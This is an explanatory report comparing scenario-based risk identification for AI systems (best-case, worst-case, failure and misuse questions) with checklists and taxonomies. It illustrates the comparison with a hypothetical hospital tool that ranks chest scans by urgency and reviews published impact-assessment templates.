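# Scenario-led risk identification for AI systems: best-case, worst-case, failure and misuse analysis compared with risk checklists

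## What risk identification is, and how a scenario differs from a checklist

Risk identification means listing what could go wrong with a system before estimating how likely or how bad each thing is. It is the first step of risk assessment, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long practised and which developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow. Some people describe a course of events and look for the harm in it, some go through categories of risk, and others use a diagram of the system to ask how its parts could interact badly. Whether scenarios turn up risks that checklists miss is largely an empirical question, but the answer depends on what "scenario" and "checklist" mean, and people use both words in quite different ways.

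### Where identification sits in risk assessment

ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Under the New South Wales Government's *Risk Management Process*, public agencies identify risks by asking what can happen and why. They then analyse how likely and how serious the consequences are, and how far they can rely on existing safeguards. Finally, they evaluate whether the resulting level of risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes identification as "finding, recognising, and describing risks". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds, drawing on ISO's vocabulary, that the description should include sources, events, causes and potential consequences.

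Everything after identification works on the list that identification produced. A definition that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, and that Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply to AI, makes the dependence easy to see. It treats risk as a set of triplets:

R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, pₙ, xₙ⟩}

Each s is a scenario, p is its likelihood and x its consequences. Risk identification lists the scenarios, and risk analysis estimates p and x for each. If x is a single figure for harm and the scenarios do not overlap, the expected harm is the sum of p × x over all scenarios. Better data can correct a wrong value of p, which can make this sum too high or too low. But a missing scenario can only lower the sum, and improving the estimates for the other scenarios will not reveal the omission.

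Australian law on offshore oil and gas has the same structure. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), a guidance note from the offshore safety regulator, explains that an operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, then assess the risk "associated with each of those hazards", then find measures to reduce that risk. An operator that misses a hazard will not assess its risk or find measures to reduce it. NOPSEMA therefore advises operators to keep identification separate from the later stages at all but very simple facilities, and not to dismiss a hazard just because it seems unlikely. Judgements of likelihood often assume that the existing controls work.

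A missed risk can be found later by repeating the identification, but something usually has to prompt this. When ISO (2018) revised its standard, it put more emphasis on revisiting each stage in light of new knowledge, and NOPSEMA expects operators to repeat identification after a modification, after a major accident and at set intervals. Until identification is repeated, a short list of risks is poor evidence of safety. NOPSEMA points out that an earlier study may have found no hazards because the team did it badly, because someone screened hazards out on a false assumption, or because the facility has changed since. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, does not show that the risks are low when it finds nothing, particularly if the testers had little access or time.

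### The basic terms

A hazard is a source or condition that can lead to harm, and harm is the damage itself, to a person, group, organisation or society. For example, high voltage in a switch cabinet is a hazard that can harm an electrician by burning them. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the same hazard can carry different risks. High voltage poses a much lower risk behind a locked steel door than beside a playground. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives much the same definitions, following an ISO guide on safety, and recommends them to AI developers.

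Writers on AI do not all define a hazard this way. Bengio and colleagues define it as an event or activity, while in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) it is often a capability or tendency of the model. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish hazards, which have some inherently harmful property, from sources such as poor data or unclear decision-making authority, which can still lead to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) acknowledges that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective. The definition affects which risks an assessor identifies. An assessor who equates hazards with capabilities will study the model and may overlook the organisation that uses it. Ziosi and colleagues find that many safety frameworks at leading AI companies tend to focus on capabilities and examine the setting in which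 people use a model less systematically. Thresholds have a similar effect. Feakins and colleagues cite work that counts only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, and ask whether a badly specified goal is no longer a hazard if the harm is smaller.

A scenario describes a course of events that leads from a starting situation to an outcome. For example, an electrician hears from a colleague that the current is off, opens the cabinet and touches a live bar. A checklist is a fixed list of risks or questions that the assessor goes through item by item, such as whether the cabinet is locked and whether the isolating switch has a label. Both answers can be yes and the electrician can still get burnt, because neither question covers what the colleague said. Someone writing the scenario could also miss the label, which the checklist covers.

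Scenarios and checklists can overlap. In the what-if technique, which NOPSEMA describes, a team works through prepared questions, such as what happens if a shut-down valve fails to close. Each question prompts the team to think through a course of events, but the questions often come from other people's experience, so NOPSEMA thinks the technique shares some of the checklist's limits. The impact assessment templates that ask for a best case, a worst case, a failure and a misuse also combine the two forms. Each item is a scenario prompt, a question that asks the assessor to describe a course of events, but the set of prompts is fixed. It is more useful to distinguish the two forms by whether the list's author supplies the content beforehand or the assessor supplies it at the time.

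Three more terms concern lists and how to judge them.

- A taxonomy is an ordered set of risk categories and subcategories. One used in aviation separates unsafe acts by individuals from conditions within the system, then splits the unsafe acts into errors and violations.
- A risk domain is a broad area of risk, such as privacy or cyberattack. Touzet and colleagues observe that published AI risk scenarios tend to stay within one domain.
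- Coverage is the share of the real or known risks that a method finds. If investigators know of twenty risks and a method turns up twelve, its coverage is 60 per cent.

Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has the full list of real risks. Researchers have to assemble a substitute, which has its own gaps. Incident databases, for example, rely heavily on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these may favour events that attracted publicity over the most probable or most severe ones.

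### Three starting points: a story, a list, a model of the system

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for use by companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They selected ten techniques from more than a hundred and assigned scenario analysis, the fishbone method and taxonomies to risk identification. Because they focused on catastrophe, they left out many methods designed for hardware faults or routine human work, some of which might suit an ordinary workplace better. They compared the techniques by argument and by reference to standards, and did not test them against one another.

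Scenario analysis starts from a story and reasons forward. A group picks a few driving forces, meaning events or trends that could shape the future, and combines them in every consistent way. In an example Koessler and Schuett take from the energy industry, the development of natural gas may be favourable or unfavourable, and the government may direct the industry or leave it alone, which gives four scenarios. The group works out how each could unfold, then discusses what risks it would create or worsen. A variant for emergencies starts with a bad event, such as the leak of a model, and traces the consequences. Scenario analysis makes people consider several futures instead of one, but it has no rule for choosing the driving forces, so the results depend heavily on who takes part. Koessler and Schuett also report little evidence that scenarios made this way come true. This is a bigger problem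 for forecasting than for identifying risks, because a scenario that never happens can still help people spot a hazard.

The fishbone method works backwards from an undesired event to its causes, using categories fixed in advance. The group writes the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, draws the categories as bones (equipment, people, environment and so on), and keeps asking why until the answers stop being useful. If the event is an aircraft tyre failing, the group might write "mismatched tyres" under equipment, then trace the mismatch to the replacement of an old tyre with a newer version. Koessler and Schuett think the method is less likely than plain brainstorming to miss a source of risk, though they cite no experiment on this. The method handles feedback loops badly, and a group that forgets a category will miss the causes that belong in it. It also adds only causes, so somebody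 must already have thought of the event itself.

An assessor who starts from a taxonomy does not need a scenario. To build a taxonomy, a group collects known risks, sorts them into categories that don't overlap and together cover the field, and then tries to fill the gaps, which can reveal new risks. For example, Avin and colleagues classified global catastrophes by the critical system affected, how the damage spreads and how prevention fails. The only AI risk they mentioned was weaponisation. Koessler and Schuett recombined the same categories and found another risk, in which food supply chains come to rely completely on AI because people overtrust machines, and then break down. They recommend taxonomies more strongly than the other two identification techniques, but they warn that a complete taxonomy is rarely possible and advise companies to keep at least two.

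Taxonomies also supply the items for checklists, which Koessler and Schuett place at the evaluation stage, as a way to spread routine decisions across an organisation. NOPSEMA lists checklists as an identification tool, but only for a final check that other studies have missed nothing, because checklists may omit hazards specific to one facility and "do not encourage lateral thinking". Both sources give checklists a supporting role, so an experiment that uses a checklist as the only method tests it in a way that neither recommends, although plenty of organisations may use it that way.

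A system-model method derives hazards from a diagram or description of the system's parts and their interactions. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to the properties of a process to find possibilities such as no flow or more pressure. In system-theoretic process analysis, analysts draw the system as loops of control and feedback and look for control actions that would be unsafe. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a language model's release, in which an automated policy check approves a disguised request for dangerous laboratory instructions and the human override comes too late. The analyst derives the scenario last, from the diagram, so a part or connection missing from the diagram is easy to miss in the analysis. NOPSEMA notes that, even with a good diagram, a hazard and operability study may overlook interactions between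 sections because the team examines one section at a time.

Koessler and Schuett class system-theoretic process analysis as a risk analysis technique, as do Bengio and colleagues. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many techniques fit more than one stage, so a method's label is a poor guide to whether it can find risks.

### Three meanings of "scenario"

Writers on risk use "scenario" for at least three different things. One is a story in which somebody in a particular place uses the system and somebody benefits or is harmed. The story is meant to help the assessor picture people and circumstances that a category name does not bring to mind. Koessler and Schuett's scenario analysis is similar, though its characters are mostly companies and governments.

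Touzet and colleagues use "scenario" more strictly, to mean a causal chain from one hazard to a concrete harm. A well-formed chain names the initiating hazard, the conditions that must hold, the intermediate events in order, the points where safeguards succeed or fail, and the final harm. It doesn't need characters. Analysts build these chains largely to assign probabilities to the steps, and they may build them after the risks have been identified. Under *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), developers first gather risks from the literature and from open-ended red-teaming, then write step-by-step scenarios of how those risks could lead to harm, so each scenario explains a risk that is already on the list. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) combines the two senses of "scenario". Assessors start from aspects of the system such as its capabilities, construct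 causal chains, and develop "detailed narratives" for the same pathways.

In software inspection, a scenario can be a set of instructions for one reviewer to check a document for a single kind of fault, such as missing functions, while other reviewers may look for other kinds. This type of scenario contains no narrative and can look much like a short, specialised checklist.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If reviewers with reading instructions find more faults than reviewers with a general checklist, the cause could be narrower attention or a better division of labour, and neither is a reason to expect a story about a patient to help. Causal chains might improve probability estimates but not coverage. People who write narratives might name more varied harms without tracing any of them back to a hazard.

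### The running example

From here on, this report uses the example of an imaginary hospital tool that ranks chest scans by urgency. The tool estimates how soon a radiologist should see each new scan and places it in the queue accordingly, so a suspected collapsed lung comes before a routine check. Radiologists still read every scan and write every report. The hospital hopes the tool will shorten the wait for the patients who most need treatment.

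## Best-case, worst-case, failure and misuse questions: what each one finds

Before the hospital starts using its ranking tool, a team might fill in an impact assessment form that asks about the best case, the worst case, failure and misuse. Published forms combine these questions in different ways, and small differences in wording can determine whether a team considers some kinds of harm. The best and worst cases are outcomes, while failure concerns how the system runs and misuse concerns what people do with it. A worst case can therefore involve a failure, a misuse or neither.

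### How the templates word their questions

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, wrote the user guide *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) for products much like the chest-scan tool. Developers would have to complete the assessment before training or testing a product on the National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of X-rays and other scans that the National Health Service (NHS) was planning. The project team meets for two to three hours to work through four groups of prompts. The team describes the project, considers ethical issues common in healthcare AI, writes scenarios, then lists the harms from those scenarios and judges how important, urgent, difficult and detectable each one is.

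In the scenario part, the team describes benefits and harms for different people in three scenarios: the best case, the worst case with the system working as designed, and the worst case with the system not working in some way. The team also sets out what success would require, such as infrastructure and information sharing between staff, and what might get in the way. Unintentional misuse comes earlier, among the ethical issues, along with poor staff training, "scope creep" and environmental impact. If a team divides a three-hour meeting evenly among the four parts, it has 45 minutes for the scenarios, or 15 minutes for each.

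In a longer case study with the same title, the Ada Lovelace Institute summarises the exercise slightly differently, pairing the best case with a system that works as designed and the worst case with one that doesn't. A team that followed this summary could miss serious harm from a system that works as designed. According to the case study, the institute chose scenarios because it hoped that people who were not used to discussing ethics would find a best and a worst case easier than the categories used in other impact assessments, such as privacy, health and economic impact. It also wanted the exercise to cover harms to society as well as to individual patients, but its stated reason for the format was ease of use. It did not claim to have shown that scenarios find more risks than categories do.

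Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics agency, prepared a similar process for government agencies that use algorithms. The best-case prompts in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (2023) include the question "Who might miss out or be disadvantaged in this scenario?" For the worst case, agencies describe what happens both when the system works as intended and when it fails. They also consider who might benefit in each scenario, what headlines could appear, who would be accountable for the harm and who would put it right.

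The form that agencies fill in is much shorter. In data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire*, one question covers the best case and two cover the worst. The questions don't distinguish between working and failing, or ask who misses out. The instructions recommend reading the guide alongside the form, but an official who skips the guide will see neither prompt. The form also restricts both cases to scenarios that could "realistically arise" and immediately asks how likely they are. This mixes identification with analysis, which NOPSEMA advises against. Malicious attacks and misinformation appear only in a later section on safety and security, while errors appear in several later parts of the form.

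Machine-learning researchers see related questions when they submit papers. In its checklist guidelines, NeurIPS (2022), one of the field's main conferences, asks authors to consider harms in three situations: people use the technology as intended and it works correctly, people use it as intended but it gives incorrect results, or people misuse it, intentionally or not. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for language-processing research, based its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* largely on an earlier NeurIPS checklist. The ACL checklist lists the same situations but asks about "benefits or harms" in each. Neither checklist uses the words "best case" or "worst case". In both, the three situations appear only in the guidance. The question authors answer is whether they discussed any potential negative impacts or risks, so an author who discussed one situation and ignored the other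 two could truthfully say yes.

In the impact assessment template that Microsoft (2022) released for outside use, a product team lists the benefits and harms of each intended use for each affected group. In a separate part on adverse impact, the team describes unsupported uses, known limitations, predictable failures and misuse, "whether intentional or unintentional". The template contains no best-case or worst-case question. In the accompanying guide, Microsoft (2022) comes close to a worst-case question by suggesting that teams "imagine a very negative news story about the system". Microsoft also suggests that they think like a hacker and consider what a non-expert might assume about the system.

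### What became of the NHS process

When the Ada Lovelace Institute published its guide in February 2022, the imaging platform was still a proposal and the assessment had not yet gone through a trial. The institute wrote that further study would have to show "how effective it proves at foreseeing which impacts may arise".

It is unclear whether anyone carried out that study. NHS England's web page *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, describes the assessment as "being trialled" for access to imaging collections such as the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. That description is probably old, since the programme has ended, according to a notice on the same page. The page gives no results, and none appear to be public.

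The health department also cut the total budget promised to the NHS AI Lab, the institute's partner in the project, from £250 million to £139 million, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m*. Whether the cut affected the trial is unknown. An independent evaluation credited the Lab with a "transformative impact", according to University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, but it covered the whole programme and is not evidence that one of the Lab's questionnaires finds the right risks. The British guide is therefore useful as a carefully worded set of questions, but there is no known record of what teams found when they answered them.

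### Two outcomes and three ways of operating

Asking simply for "the worst case" leaves out a piece of information. Let H be the harm in the most harmful scenario a team can think of when the tool works, when it fails and when someone misuses it. The worst case overall is the largest of the three:

H(worst) = max{H(works), H(fails), H(misused)}

A correct answer names one scenario and leaves out the other two. For the chest-scan tool, a team would probably describe a collapsed lung that the tool ranked as routine, which is a failure. If the next question is about failure, the team may well describe the same case again. It would then have found only one risk from two questions, and it still wouldn't have considered what harm the tool could do when it works correctly. Experiments would be needed to show how much the wording changes what people write, but a correct answer needs to name only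 one scenario either way.

Combining the two outcomes with the three ways of operating gives six cells. The table fills them in for the chest-scan tool.

| How the tool operates | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| It works, and staff use it as intended | Patients with urgent scans get a reading sooner, while patients with less urgent scans wait longer | Low-ranked scans stay unread for weeks, and a slow-growing cancer spreads |
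| It fails | The tool goes down, and staff notice at once and sort the scans by hand, provided that someone still knows how | A scanner update changes the images, and for days the tool ranks collapsed lungs as routine |
| Someone misuses it | Emergency doctors treat a high rank as a tip-off and reach a patient sooner, then come to depend on it | Emergency doctors send patients home because their scans rank low, before a radiologist has read them |

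In the lower two rows, "best case" has to mean the best outcome still possible, which may be a small benefit or only a failure that does little damage.

The three rows are a simplification, because a tool can work or fail while someone misuses it. Suppose the hospital runs children's scans through a tool meant for adults. The ranks might be right or wrong, and a full grid would have a row for each, making eight cells. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review put both cases under misuse, which is simpler and probably good enough for most purposes.

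Of the published question sets, only ACL Rolling Review's covers all six cells. NeurIPS covers harms in all three rows but no benefits. The scenario sections of the British and New Zealand guides cover three cells, the two in the top row and the worst case under failure, and leave misuse or attacks to other sections. Microsoft's template covers four cells, with questions on the benefits and harms of intended use, the harm from failure and the harm from misuse. But a prompt that covers a cell does not guarantee an answer. ACL Rolling Review's guidance fits all six cells into one sentence, whereas a team using Microsoft's template has to fill in separate boxes for failure and misuse.

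### The best case: conditions for success and people left out

Even in the best case, the chest-scan tool carries a risk, because moving one patient forward makes others wait longer. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes to read a scan, twelve scans are waiting, and the last to arrive shows a collapsed lung. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, that patient waits 110 minutes. If the tool moves the scan to the front, that patient's wait falls to zero, but the other eleven patients each wait ten minutes longer. Those extra waits add up to 110 minutes, so the total waiting time stays the same.

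This trade-off is clearly good for the patients as a group, because a collapsed lung can kill and most of the others can wait ten more minutes. But the tool has only moved the waiting from one patient to the rest. The general claim that it "reduces waiting times" leaves this out. The New Zealand question about who might miss out helps identify the people affected, who are everyone with a less urgent scan, on every shift, even when nothing goes wrong. Some of them may also be in pain or unable to go home until they get a result.

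The best case also shows what the benefit depends on. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks teams how people would ideally interact with the system, which steps in the workflow depend on others and what infrastructure they need. The chest-scan team might answer that a radiologist is on duty at night, that scans reach the tool within minutes, and that the ward acts on an urgent report straight away. Each of these conditions is a risk if it isn't met. If nobody reads scans between midnight and six, a scan showing a collapsed lung waits five hours even if the tool puts it at the top of the queue at one o'clock. The tool has not failed and nobody has misused it, so a team that asked only about failure and misuse could easily overlook this risk.

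Teams have little evidence to draw on when they list such conditions. Angus Ramsay, who studied AI for chest diagnosis in the NHS, says in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) that his team chose the subject partly because there was limited evidence on how organisations choose and introduce AI, and how they fare with it.

The best-case question is weak at finding risks because the people who answer it usually want the project to go ahead, and "faster diagnosis" is a complete answer to a question about benefits. Most of the risks come from the follow-up questions about hurdles, conditions and people left out. The best-case box on the New Zealand form covers only who benefits, why, and how likely this is, so an agency could fill it in without identifying any risks. Even with good follow-up questions, a team that imagines success will tend to find lost benefits and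 small disadvantages, and it has little reason to consider that someone could die.

### The worst case when the tool works

To find serious harm in normal operation, the team has to assume that the tool ranks every scan correctly and ask how badly things could still turn out. Because the tool reorders the queue, waiting can build up at the bottom. Suppose 62 scans arrive each day and the radiologists can read 60. After thirty days, sixty scans are unread, which is one day's work. If the radiologists read scans in order of arrival, each new patient waits about a day. If they always read the most urgent scans first, most patients get a reading on the day of the scan, but the sixty patients whom the tool ranked lowest are still waiting, and some may have waited for most of the month.

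A patient whose scan keeps being left for later could have a slow-growing tumour. The tool would correctly rank that scan below a collapsed lung each day, so tests of its accuracy would not reveal a problem, and average waiting times would look fine too. The harm comes from a correct ranking combined with a small shortage of staff and no limit on how long a scan can wait. The hospital could set such a limit quite cheaply, so it would do well to find this risk before it starts using the tool.

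A team answering an unqualified worst-case question could still think of this scenario, but it might instead answer with deaths caused by a broken or hacked tool. A separate question about a working system rules out those answers. This is the main advantage that the British and New Zealand guides have over the New Zealand form. NeurIPS gets the same advantage without mentioning a worst case, by asking about harms when the technology is "functioning correctly".

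Slow harms are easier to miss. The word "worst" suggests a disaster, and asking about media headlines probably reinforces this, because newspapers report events. Headline prompts do make a team look at its own system as an outsider would, and they call for something more concrete than "reputational damage". But some harms never become an event. *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit*, published on the British government's website, gives the example of Marco, whose organisation uses AI to automate routine tasks. Members of his team may become less productive because the remaining work is mentally tiring. Since many other things could explain the drop, the organisation may never connect it to AI and may go on to automate more.

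Something similar could happen to the radiologists. Before the hospital had the tool, difficult scans arrived mixed with easy ones. Now the difficult ones come first, and the radiologists may be tired by the time they reach the rest. If this made them overlook one more finding in every thousand scans, a hospital that reads sixty scans a day would miss about 22 more findings a year, spread over many patients and several radiologists. The total harm could exceed that of a single dramatic failure, but no individual miss would look like the worst case. The team would be more likely to find this problem if asked what changes after two years of successful use, but none of these templates includes that among its scenario questions.

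### Failure: errors, outages and the limits of the specification

Questions about failure work best when the team knows what kinds of failure to look for. Microsoft asks teams to identify predictable failures, "including false positive and false negative results", and its guide uses the example of a system that blocks suspicious websites. If the system blocks a legitimate site, a false positive, users cannot reach it and its owner loses traffic. If it lets a harmful site through, a false negative, users see malicious content, which may be worse for children. The two errors harm different people, and a team that thought only about "failure" in general might describe just one.

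When the chest-scan tool produces a false negative, a patient with a collapsed lung gets a low rank and waits for hours. False positives do less obvious harm by making radiologists read normal scans before urgent ones. Each scan takes ten minutes, so ten false alarms ahead of a patient with a collapsed lung delay that patient by 100 minutes. Staff may also stop trusting high ranks after enough false alarms.

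It also matters how visible the failure is. Staff will notice within minutes if the tool stops altogether, but if a software update on the scanner changes the contrast of the images, the tool may keep producing plausible but wrong ranks, and nobody may notice until a patient comes to harm. Microsoft's word "predictable" could lead a team to overlook such cases, especially as Microsoft tells teams to anticipate "known failures". Elsewhere in its guide, however, Microsoft asks about harm from unforeseen failures and about a model that grows less accurate as hospital practice changes.

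Most of the templates leave out the best case under failure, a useful cell in which the team asks what would have to be true for a breakdown to do little harm. In the chest-scan example, the queue would return to order of arrival, and someone who knew how would check the waiting scans for emergencies. After two years with the tool, junior staff may never have sorted a queue by hand, and the rota may no longer include anyone with that job. The British guide mentions loss of skills, but as a separate ethical issue, where a team might not connect it with an outage. The data.govt.nz questionnaire comes close to covering this cell, because it includes questions about contingency plans, how to shut the algorithm down and whom to inform if its performance drops.

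Every failure question assumes that the team can tell a failure from normal operation, which depends on the specification, the description of what the system should do. Microsoft's guide has a good example, though it uses it for a different purpose. An imaginary hospital system predicts how long surgery patients will stay, to help staff allocate beds. Patients on low incomes may have left hospital early because they could not afford to stay longer. The system learns this pattern and predicts short stays for similar patients, who may then find it harder to get a bed even when seriously ill.

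Whether the system has failed depends on its specification. If poor patients do leave early, it may predict length of stay accurately, but it has failed badly if the specification is to give beds to the patients who need them. The chest-scan tool could have the same problem. Suppose it learned urgency from records of how soon radiologists used to read each scan, and scans from one outlying clinic always waited longer because they arrived by courier. The tool may learn to rank that clinic's patients lower, and it will still do well when engineers test it against the old records.

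The grid can handle such a case if the team asks about both rows, since the harm belongs in one or the other. If engineers and managers answer separately, both groups may miss it. The engineers may leave it out because the tool meets its specification, while the managers may assume that a tool that passed its tests is safe in normal use. Sometimes nobody has specified the thing that matters, such as the longest acceptable wait. A failure question will then miss the harm because the tool violates no requirement.

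### Misuse: unintended uses and the people behind them

Misuse analysis has an older history in security engineering. A use case is a standard way for software designers to describe how someone uses a system to get something done. Around 2000, the Norwegian researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed the reverse, a "misuse case", which describes how someone could use the system to cause harm. They drew both in the same diagram, with misuse cases in black, and added arrows to show which functions a misuse threatens and which new functions would make the misuse harder.

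One use case for the chest-scan tool is a radiologist changing a patient's rank by hand. In the corresponding misuse case, the misuser is someone with a stolen password who moves a patient down the queue. The hospital could respond by logging every manual change and asking a second person to confirm it. The confirmation step is a new use case, so the team asks how someone might abuse that too, perhaps by flooding the second person with requests. This procedure is more systematic than an open question about misuse because the team goes through the functions one at a time, but it depends on the list of functions being complete.

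Sindre and Opdahl counted inadvertent misusers as well as attackers. Most of the AI templates also include unintentional misuse, but they differ on what counts as misuse. In Microsoft's hospital-bed example, the team first lists every use it can think of, "no matter how outlandish", and then sorts the uses into intended, unsupported and misuse. A member of staff who hacks the system to change nurses' shifts is classed as misuse. Unsupported uses include hospital staff denying treatment when the system predicts a full ward, and insurers refusing to pay for stays longer than predicted. If misuse means any use that the system was not meant for, all three belong in the same row. The insurers are perhaps the most valuable find, because they are outside the hospital, need not break into anything, and may be using a perfectly accurate prediction.

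Users may be tempted to misuse the chest-scan tool in the same way. Its rank indicates how soon a radiologist should look at a scan, but on a busy night an emergency doctor may read a low rank as "nothing wrong" and send the patient home. This habit can start with the best case under misuse, in which a doctor notices a high rank, sees the patient early and prevents a death. Colleagues hear about it and begin to check the ranks themselves. After a few months the department relies on the rank as a kind of diagnosis, although nobody has tested the tool for this and the radiologists may not know. A team that considers only harmful misuse will identify the risk of a patient being wrongly sent home, but may miss the successes that made doctors trust the rank. The British guide's term "scope creep" describes this well, but a team that finds it in a list of ethical issues still has to work out how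 it could happen.

The New Zealand form gives more attention to attackers than to helpful staff. Its safety section covers cyberattacks, data poisoning (tampering with the data a system learns from) and misinformation. A question about how far users might rely on recommendations over their own judgement could bring up the emergency doctors, but it appears several pages earlier, under governance. NeurIPS limits the misuse question differently, by asking authors to point out negative applications to which they see "a direct path". Someone who improves image generation might therefore mention faked videos, while someone who develops a general method for training neural networks need not. This keeps authors from speculating endlessly but leaves out harms that come about through several people's actions.

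Asking about misuse directs attention to the person who misuses the system, which can put the blame in the wrong place. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives failures in staff training and support as an example of unintentional misuse. If the emergency doctor misreads the rank because the hospital never explained what it means, the problem began with management. A team that writes "doctor misuses rank" may propose an on-screen warning when the department needs training and more staff at night.

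Some harms occur without anyone misusing the system. Suppose urgent waits improve so much that the hospital leaves a radiologist's post vacant. Family doctors hear that the service is quick and refer more patients. The queue gets longer, and patients with low-ranked scans wait for weeks. The managers, family doctors and radiologists have all acted reasonably, and the tool has worked as designed. This scenario belongs in the same cell as the month-long backlog, but a team looking for someone who did something wrong will miss it. The New Zealand form's question about "who is likely to be held accountable" could help if the team treats a blank answer as a warning. It could also lead the team to drop the scenario because they can't fill in the box.

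## The case for starting from scenarios

People who recommend scenarios give several reasons, and some could be right even if others are wrong. They say that risk is a property of a situation rather than of a type of system, that tracing a course of events shows where someone could intervene, that stories help affected people share what they know, and that open questions can uncover risks nobody has named yet. For example, a scenario might show a hospital where to put a safeguard without revealing any risk that a checklist would have missed.

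### Risk belongs to a situation

The European Union's AI Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), mainly by area of use. AI used as a safety component of a medical device is high-risk, so the chest-scan tool would probably get the same label in every hospital. Suppose one hospital has a radiologist on duty all night and a limit on how long any scan may wait. A second hospital has neither, and many of its patients live far away and have no family doctor to follow up on a late result. Patients at the second hospital are in more danger, even though both hospitals use the same tool.

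Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Assessment* that the Act's categories are too coarse to capture such differences. Working from drafts of the Act up to January 2024, they warn that rules tied to broad areas of use may be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. They want assessors to describe a concrete scenario in terms of four components borrowed from research on climate risk. Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

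- Hazard has its usual meaning. Examples are outdated training data and a model whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Exposure means the people and values within reach of the hazard, such as defendants and equality before the law.
- Vulnerability means whatever makes them easier to harm. Poverty is one example, and another is a judge who knows little about data and trusts the prediction too much.
- Response means the safeguards already in place, such as a rule against using postcodes, which can reveal ethnic or social background.

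Each component has several "drivers", and the size of the risk depends on how they interact. For example, software that predicts reoffending may overestimate it in one ethnic group because of outdated data. This error does less damage if lawyers can see how the software reaches its predictions, because they may then notice it and get it corrected. The assessor uses the scenario to estimate likelihood and severity, and a matrix converts the two into one of the Act's four risk levels. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one setting and limited-risk in another.

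A last calculation checks whether the restrictions that come with that level are proportionate:

W = (I × a) ÷ (C × b)

I is how severely the restrictions interfere with a value that the software serves, such as public safety. C is how important it is, in this scenario, to protect a competing value, such as the principle that courts punish people only for their own guilt. a and b are the general weights of the two values. Novelli and colleagues suggest that W should be between 1 and 4. In their example, I is 16 and the other three numbers are 4, so W is 64 ÷ 16 = 4, which is just acceptable. If C were 2, W would be 8 and the assessor would have to reconsider the level. The result is very sensitive to numbers that somebody has to choose, and they accept that nobody can fix binding values for fundamental rights in advance.

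This is a good argument for describing the situation before judging the size of a risk. It is a weaker argument for using scenarios to identify risks, because Novelli and colleagues mostly criticize the Act for assessing risks wrongly rather than for omitting them. They note that a reader can easily infer the drivers in their example from the Act itself. Still, familiar items can combine into a risk that nobody had listed. The month-long wait for low-ranked scans is an example, since none of its causes looks alarming alone.

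The main difficulty is choosing the driving forces. Koessler and Schuett complained that scenario analysis has no rule for choosing them, and the same problem arises here. An assessor who doesn't think of night staffing will leave it out of the scenario. Novelli and colleagues suggest that organisations could use the method to contest a high-risk label, which would also give some assessors a motive to leave things out.

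They answer that the European Commission could name the key drivers for each area of use, and national authorities could then apply them to particular cases. This would save work and leave less room for arbitrary choices. Enforcement might still differ between countries, but they think that sensitivity to context requires some variation, and that the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice could supervise it. However, an official list of drivers is itself a more detailed checklist. It may suit a regulator who wants consistent decisions, but it is less open-ended than a team looking for unfamiliar risks would want.

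### A course of events shows where to intervene

The label "misinformation" names a harm but doesn't identify who could have prevented it. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, argue that comparing possible futures helps people identify who is responsible and where they could step in. In the chest-scan example, several steps, from missing training to short staffing at night, lead to the emergency doctor sending a patient home because of a low rank. Each step calls for a different safeguard from a different person.

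The same researchers tried this on a larger scale in *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023). Participants each wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, could harm the news environment five years later. Each story needed a time and place, characters with motives, and a plot that led to some impact. The same harm often had different causes in different stories. For example, poor-quality news resulted from journalists failing to foresee the software's errors in some stories, and from publishers cutting costs or people trying to deceive the public in others.

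The researchers then asked each writer whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would change the story. In each of the three groups, between 34 and 44 per cent expected the duty to be highly effective. But 29 per cent of content creators thought it would do nothing, compared with 18 per cent of technology developers and 15 per cent of news consumers. Some sceptics expected malicious people to ignore the rule, and others thought readers would stop noticing the labels. Some who expected a partial effect pointed out that publishers would still save money by using AI. These answers are only opinions about what labels would do, but they show how a scenario lets someone test a safeguard against a particular sequence of events, which is hard to do with the word "misinformation" alone.

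Many writers also included remedies in their stories without being asked. A few later suggested allowing only vetted staff to use generative AI, an idea the researchers had not seen in the debate over the AI Act. Not every suggestion was workable, since a complete ban, for example, could conflict with freedom of expression.

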